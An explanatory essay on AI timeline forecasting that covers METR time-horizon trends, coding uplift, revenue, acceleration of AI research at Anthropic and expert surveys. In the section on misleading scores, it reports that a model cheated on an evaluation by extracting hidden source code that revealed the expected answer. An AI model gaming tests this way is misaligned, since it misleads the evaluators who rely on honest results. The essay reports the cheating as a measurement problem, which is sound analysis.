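P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever b is. As an illustration, if h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance at tasks of just under 7 hours, but a 99% chance only at tasks of about 16 minutes.

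A 27-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because the fifth fault may not be visible until someone has fixed the fourth.

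### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported results on longer and harder tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

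A rough check gives a similar pace. METR's figure for March 2025 was about one hour, and going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The update also shows that a noisy measurement can easily mislead. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, published only weeks later, made her think she had been much too conservative. If the November figure is right, her original forecast was quite good.

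METR tested models on some tasks that need judgement and can't be checked quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of these tests. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

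Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that there were few of these judgement tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them. Faisal also reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Timing people has become very expensive. METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work to have two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. It would need 200,000 hours if each task took a working year, so nobody is likely to measure a one-year horizon the way METR measured a two-hour one.

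### From a trend to a date

Suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, so AI would reach the milestone in autumn 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

The horizon of 27 hours could be badly wrong without changing these dates much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have used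 more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

A larger correction might be needed because METR's professionals start each task without any background. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. If that were true of every task, the 27 hours would shrink to 2.7. Making up the difference would take 3.3 more doublings, or one year at the current pace.

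### Which horizon would count

The choice of 2,000 hours matters more than any of these corrections. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an Automated Coder would need a month or a hundred years, so this table covers that range.

| Horizon required, in working time | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
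| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |
| A hundred years (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

The required reliability also matters, because a company that dismissed its programmers would want much better than even odds on each task. If b is 1, as in the earlier illustration, going from 50% to 99% reliability adds 6.6 doublings, or two years at the current pace. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

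Forecasters have mostly chosen the required horizon by judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He had no new measurement of the required horizon, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

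Perhaps no horizon corresponds to the milestone. An AI could complete year-long tasks from a perfect specification and still be bad at other parts of a programmer's job, such as remembering why colleagues built things a certain way and arguing about what to build next. Or a company might manage with an AI that has a much shorter horizon, if it could divide a year's programming into day-long pieces and have a few people check that they fit together.

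Forecasters also disagree about whether the line will stay straight. An AI that could handle projects of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so some expect each doubling to come faster than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 2,000-hour horizon then arrives in 17 months instead of 22, the hundred-year horizon in 27 months instead of 46, and every finite horizon within 36 months. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve with shrinking doubling times. But the two curves look similar at first, and a small difference in the early data can change the forecast date for a long horizon by years.

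### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers far more kinds of work than METR's tasks. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and another scores 40% on a hard one. Those scores aren't comparable by themselves, but a third model's scores on both tests show how much harder the second test is.

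Wiblin watches this index more closely than any other number. It rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But when Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures, the three that showed it were mainly about programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on those subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be less general than an index of 40 benchmarks makes it look.

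It isn't obvious what "twice as fast" means on such a scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a good vertical axis. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody has shown that one more point on a capability index is always the same gain in ability. The index can rank models, but saying that one improvement was twice as big as another requires a stronger assumption.

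Measuring tasks by how many hours they take people doesn't avoid this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly each time task length was multiplied by the same amount. This supports extrapolating from hours to days, but difficulty could still level off again, or rise steeply, among tasks that take months.

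Individual points can also mislead. Anthropic's own version of the index showed six months' worth of progress in three months when the company introduced Mythos Preview, then about the old pace for the next two months. In July, Wiblin thought the simplest explanation was that Mythos was an unusually big model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since made a lasting speed-up look more likely.

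### Extrapolating coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies. With an uplift of 2, a programmer finishes two weeks' work in one. They think the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is much clearer than the horizon it would have.

Their simplest version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were:

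- a present uplift, U₀, of 2
- an uplift at the Automated Coder milestone, U₁, of 20
- a doubling time, D, of five months

The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The wait is therefore

D × log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)] = 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. On the way, uplift rises from 2 to 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty.

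The next table changes one input at a time. Some of the alternatives come from evidence Lifland and colleagues discuss, and the others are illustrative.

| Input changed | New value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | May 2028 |
| Present uplift | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
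| Doubling time | 8 months | June 2029 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 10 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32 | September 2028 |

The range is much wider if several inputs change together. A present uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months give May 2027. A present uplift of 1.2, a doubling time of eight months and a target of 32 give June 2031.

The choice of target matters least here, which supports the claim that uplift is easier to use than time horizons. Kokotajlo's full model gave a target of 32, which he reduced to 20 because the model didn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. That correction is a rough guess, but it moves the date by only four months.

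Present uplift is a bigger problem because the sources disagree. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could still differ by more than two years if one trusts METR's study and the other trusts the survey.

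Kokotajlo's doubling time depends on surveys too. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months because he gave some weight to Lifland and Greenblatt's view that growth was slower.

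People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues reply that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. That is right if, for example, people always report twice the true gain. But exaggeration could easily grow as a company becomes more excited about its own product. If the true figures had been 1.25 and 2, uplift minus one would have doubled only twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months, before any correction for Mythos. The present uplift would also be 2 rather than 4, which would make the forecast date later still.

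By November the group expected faster progress. In their newer forecast, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported uplift and got mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. That milestone is more demanding than the one the August calculation put in May 2028.

### Extrapolating revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as a third way to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. Customers have little reason to pay billions of dollars for AI that only does well on tests, so revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score. Wiblin considers the spending strong evidence that businesses get value from AI.

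Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. Over the previous five and a half months they had grown at a rate that would multiply them by 85 in a year, and if that continued they would equal the world's economic output in early 2028. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes a longer trend of tenfold growth each year, which would reach the same point in late 2029. Nobody expects either trend to continue that far, and the calculation doesn't show when growth will slow.

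Revenue also depends on things other than capability. A company can win customers from a rival without any advance in AI, or lose sales because it can't get enough chips. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the months after AI agents took off in December 2025. Demand was probably growing faster than the supply of chips, so for part of that period revenue may have measured how much computing power the companies could get.

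### Ways the scores can mislead

Developers train coding models by giving them huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the attempts that pass an automatic check. METR's original tasks have automatic checks too. A model can therefore improve faster at this kind of test than at ordinary programming, even if its developer has never seen METR's tasks.

A model may also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

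Tasks that a computer can score are a biased sample of work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Someone who treats the software horizon as AI's general horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

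Unreleased models cause an error in the other direction. METR measures public models, skips some of them, and takes at least a week or two to measure each one. Suppose a company has an unreleased model six months ahead of the public ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, its horizon would be about 86 hours when that of the public models was 27 hours. A forecast based on public models would then be six months late in predicting when the company would reach the milestone.

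### Checks from outside coding

Progress on the *Remote Labor Index* suggests that AI is improving at more than programming. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

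Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they can't go above 100, so it is better to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.70 in 13 months, doubling every 2.7 months. At that pace the score would pass 95% around the end of 2027. But the remaining projects may be the hardest, and about half of the final score came from Fable 5.2's lead over the next-best models in Anthropic's comparison. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because they come with a brief and end with something a client can inspect.

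Epoch AI used a harder test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the index barely reflected a 17-point difference in useful work. Fable 5.2 also seems much closer to replacing an employee when judged by its average score than by how many tasks it completed to the required standard.

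The models made mistakes that a benchmark would rarely catch. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to check itself. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

Running a business is even messier. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI manager in charge. By July 2026 it had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many people lose money on cafés too, but the example still shows that a system can have a very long horizon on software tasks and need supervision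 when it orders food.

### How far to trust a straight line

The best reason to trust the trend is that it has continued despite many arguments that it was about to stop. In October 2025, people in the industry said that AI agents needed continual learning or some other major advance before they could do much useful work. Two months later, programmers were handing substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although Wiblin could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. A trend that combines the work of thousands of researchers can continue even when nobody knows which idea will sustain it, because companies switch to other methods when one stops producing gains. The measurements have also held up fairly well. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. Anyone who thinks the trend will break next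 year should be able to say what will be different.

But the trend has already sped up once, when the doubling time fell from seven months to about four, and few people could have been sure of it at the time. Anyone extrapolating today has to decide whether the recent pace will last. It may owe a lot to a training method that works best where answers are easy to check, and to rapid growth in computing power. Wiblin says the world's available computing power is tripling every year, but the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. If either source of progress runs short, the trend could slow, however well it has held in the past.

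A different objection is that the trend line already overstates AI's performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the line with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' index scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

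The size of the gap is uncertain because the longer horizons are converted from index scores rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If real work is following the same trend, Naam has found an 18-month delay. A widening gap would be much more damaging to the forecasts, because the delay would keep growing.

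OpenAI's figures can support either reading. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. If b is 1 in the success curve, the horizon on this work was only about two and a half hours in October, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. But it had been doubling every 4.6 months, not far from METR's pace. The slower growth Naam reports is for 80% success, where a few persistent failures matter more.

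According to Wiblin, no existing test can answer one of the most important open questions in forecasting, which is whether AI is catching up on messy work or falling further behind. OpenAI's series could provide a partial answer if the company keeps publishing it and the mix of tasks stays about the same. At the pace of the last seven months, success on the two-to-four-hour tasks should reach about 68% by April 2027. If it is still near 50% then, anyone who has used METR's 3.6-month figure to predict when research will be automated should switch to a slower pace.

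## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the dates calculated so far assume a steady pace of progress. But progress could speed up if AI helps with AI research, or slow down if the research gets harder, so even a perfect measurement of today's pace isn't enough to determine when advanced AI will arrive.

### One speed, several arrival times

Suppose a milestone is three years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. The wait depends on how the pace changes from here.

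| What the pace does from now on | Wait |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | About 12 months |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 18 months |
| Sinks back towards the old pace, losing half of the extra speed each year | About 23 months |
| Halves every year | The milestone never arrives |

To derive these figures, measure distance in old-pace years, each being the progress that used to take a year. If the pace starts at 2 and multiplies by g every year, the distance covered after t years is

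∫₀ᵗ 2gˢ ds = 2(gᵗ − 1)/ln g

When g is 2, the distance reaches 3 old-pace years when 2ᵗ = 1 + (3 ln 2)/2 ≈ 2.04, so t is about 1.03 years. When g is ½, the distance is 2(1 − 2⁻ᵗ)/ln 2. This always stays below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 old-pace years, just short of the 3 needed to reach the milestone.

A pace that sinks towards zero is an extreme assumption, and the "never" result depends on the exact distance. If the milestone were 2.5 years away at the old pace, research at the halving pace would reach it in just under three years. The third row is a more realistic pessimistic case, because the boost fades but ordinary research continues.

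### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the pace has changed is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR to look at its internal data. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

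From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI inside the company (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They didn't test the unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to them.

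The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace in the example above stayed constant, the interval would put the milestone between 13 and 24 months away.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

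Unreleased models matter to this estimate. METR dated each one by the day most employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

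When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. At 1.4 times the old pace, the milestone in the example is 26 months away.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So nearly all of the speed-up so far seems to come from people working with AI.

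Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

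METR disclosed the pressures on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This agreement only modestly supports METR's conclusion, since METR was working from Anthropic's data.

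### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why:

1. Effective compute grows because algorithms get better and because companies use more training compute. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to supply half, algorithms must now improve three times as fast.
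2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which research output is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power stays the same, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

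Cotra allows for algorithms improving only two to three times as fast, which gives a labour uplift of four to nine before the third step. Her final estimate is roughly ten, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

If the staff are exaggerating and the true uplift is 4, then by the same formula algorithms would improve twice as fast and overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. If the true uplift is 2, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. The staff could therefore be overestimating their own speed by a factor of three and there could still be a large acceleration in overall progress, though well short of a doubling.

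### Whether the loop can feed itself

Davidson asks whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did the research but computing power stayed fixed. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

The loop speeds up only when each advance multiplies research effort by more than it multiplies the work needed for the next one. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months, and each advance triples the total research effort but makes the next one take twice as much work. The second advance then takes 8 months, the third just over 5, and the first four take 29 months in all. If a shortage of computing power limits each increase in effort to 1.5 times, the second advance takes 16 months and all four take 78.

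Davidson changed his mind most about the link from capability to research labour. He now thinks it is much stronger, because a moderate rise on the capability index came with a big rise in the amount of useful research work AI could do. Compute could still weaken this link, because AI labour has to run on chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among running agents, training models, testing ideas and serving customers.

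People usually expect a shortage of computing power to limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Suppose people spend 10 days of a 20-day project working and the other 10 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the project takes 11 days. No amount of extra labour can make the project more than twice as fast unless researchers also find a way to run fewer or smaller experiments. If the waiting took only 4 of the 20 days, the limit would be five times as fast.

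Some economists hold a strict version of this view, in which extra labour makes little difference if computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Davidson thinks the METR findings rule that version out, because AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without reaching a limit. The findings don't rule out a limit at three or four times the old pace, and he always thought limits that take effect later were the most plausible kind. So his view of this link changed only a little.

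Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This is probably the most important finding for choosing between a constant pace and a rising one, but it is also one of the hardest for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Davidson thinks effort raises AI capability slightly more than he had believed. Some recent progress came because AI had become easier to improve. For example, developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Something must have caused the speed-up, so someone who doubts that AI labour did should put more weight on this explanation.

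Compute matters to this link in two ways. Some better algorithms may appear only when developers train at a larger scale, so even a huge research effort would slow down if training runs stopped growing. The gains from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute increases the compute spent on it fiftyfold, on top of any growth in the total, but after that the share can at most double. METR's time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November, with no sign yet of this slowdown.

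Davidson concludes that the METR findings are evidence for accelerating progress, but that it "could go either way". He also expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway feedback loop, and thinks society couldn't cope with that pace.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project drew a much firmer conclusion. They first worked out how much of the speed-up came from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured in proportional terms, its share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure they use. Even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large a probability of under 4%. They concluded that it put the world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people had thought too fast.

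Greenblatt was surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The group then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run.

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain inputs |
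| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each extra index point brings | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can drive a runaway loop | Some time in 2027 |
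| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

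The straight-line forecast is perhaps the most interesting, because it doesn't need a feedback loop. It assumes the recent pace continues, and it still gives 2027. Davidson's doubts about compute therefore don't undermine it. Someone who rejects it has to argue that progress will slow, or that AI has further to go than Lifland and colleagues think.

There is a reasonable case that AI has further to go. In the median run of the older model that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests in November, which found that models settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. Epoch AI could test only public models, so companies may have better ones internally, but a gap in research taste would mean a longer wait under several of these methods.

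The February 2027 forecast deserves the least weight. The method discards more than 96% of the futures simulated by even the most aggressive version of the model and bases the forecast on the rest. Lifland and colleagues think the model itself was wrong, and the same flaws may have distorted the runs they kept. The method would make sense if the model was right and the world turned out to be unusual. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

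Nearly all of the six methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's capability index or what Anthropic's staff report, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's index exaggerated the recent growth, several of the forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

### Self-reports and a short run of data

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) later found that newer models seem to speed developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. The best-known evidence that people overestimate the speedup therefore comes from much weaker models, and nobody has an equally good measurement for current ones.

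Company surveys have other problems. In May 2026, METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Records of work avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and other people at METR disagree with his conclusion. The result gives some support to a large uplift, though more than doubling output is a much weaker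 claim than the factor of 12 that staff report.

Even accurate figures would cover only about a year of faster progress, and curves that fit so few points can give very different forecasts. Suppose AI made progress 1.2 times as fast as the historical pace in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it grows 3.5-fold again in the next six months, progress will be about 3.5 times as fast as the historical pace by May 2027. But if the May 2026 figure was really 1.4, the same method gives only 2.2 times. Nobody knows the May 2026 figure well enough to tell these cases apart.

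The comparison period also matters, because METR says that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR adds that the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get most of the questions right. It also lists reasons why the true acceleration could be higher, such as automation being closer than it appears. Tadepalli's complaint that people are revising their views too quickly is strongest here, because the evidence for a faster pace is fairly good but the evidence that the pace will keep rising is much weaker.

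### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but that average covers large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a trained model for its users.

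Suppose agents finished 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old speed. Even if checking the agents' work took no time, all the work would get done only 1.85 times as fast. In the simple version of Cotra's formula, that would raise the overall pace of progress by about 18%. This probably understates the benefit, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone and run experiments that people wouldn't have had time for. Still, the share of work that agents can finish alone falls far short of explaining a tenfold uplift.

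AI agents need more human help on longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a person had stepped in at least once on more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully after working for four to eight hours. In mid-August, the company's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures of activity. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, which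 makes it a less demanding milestone than the one Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, yet OpenAI's target date is later.

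## Combining estimates and checking them against past forecasts

The forecasts that put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 came from a few people who work closely together. Larger groups have mostly expected advanced AI to take much longer, though they were often answering a different question.

### What large groups expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

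*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll in which the median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2040 to 2050, with a nine in ten chance of it by 2075.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on general forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that a certain kind of commercial system existed. The system had to be able to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

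| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2012–2013 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| The same survey, repeated | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| The same survey, repeated | Autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
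| The same survey, repeated | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
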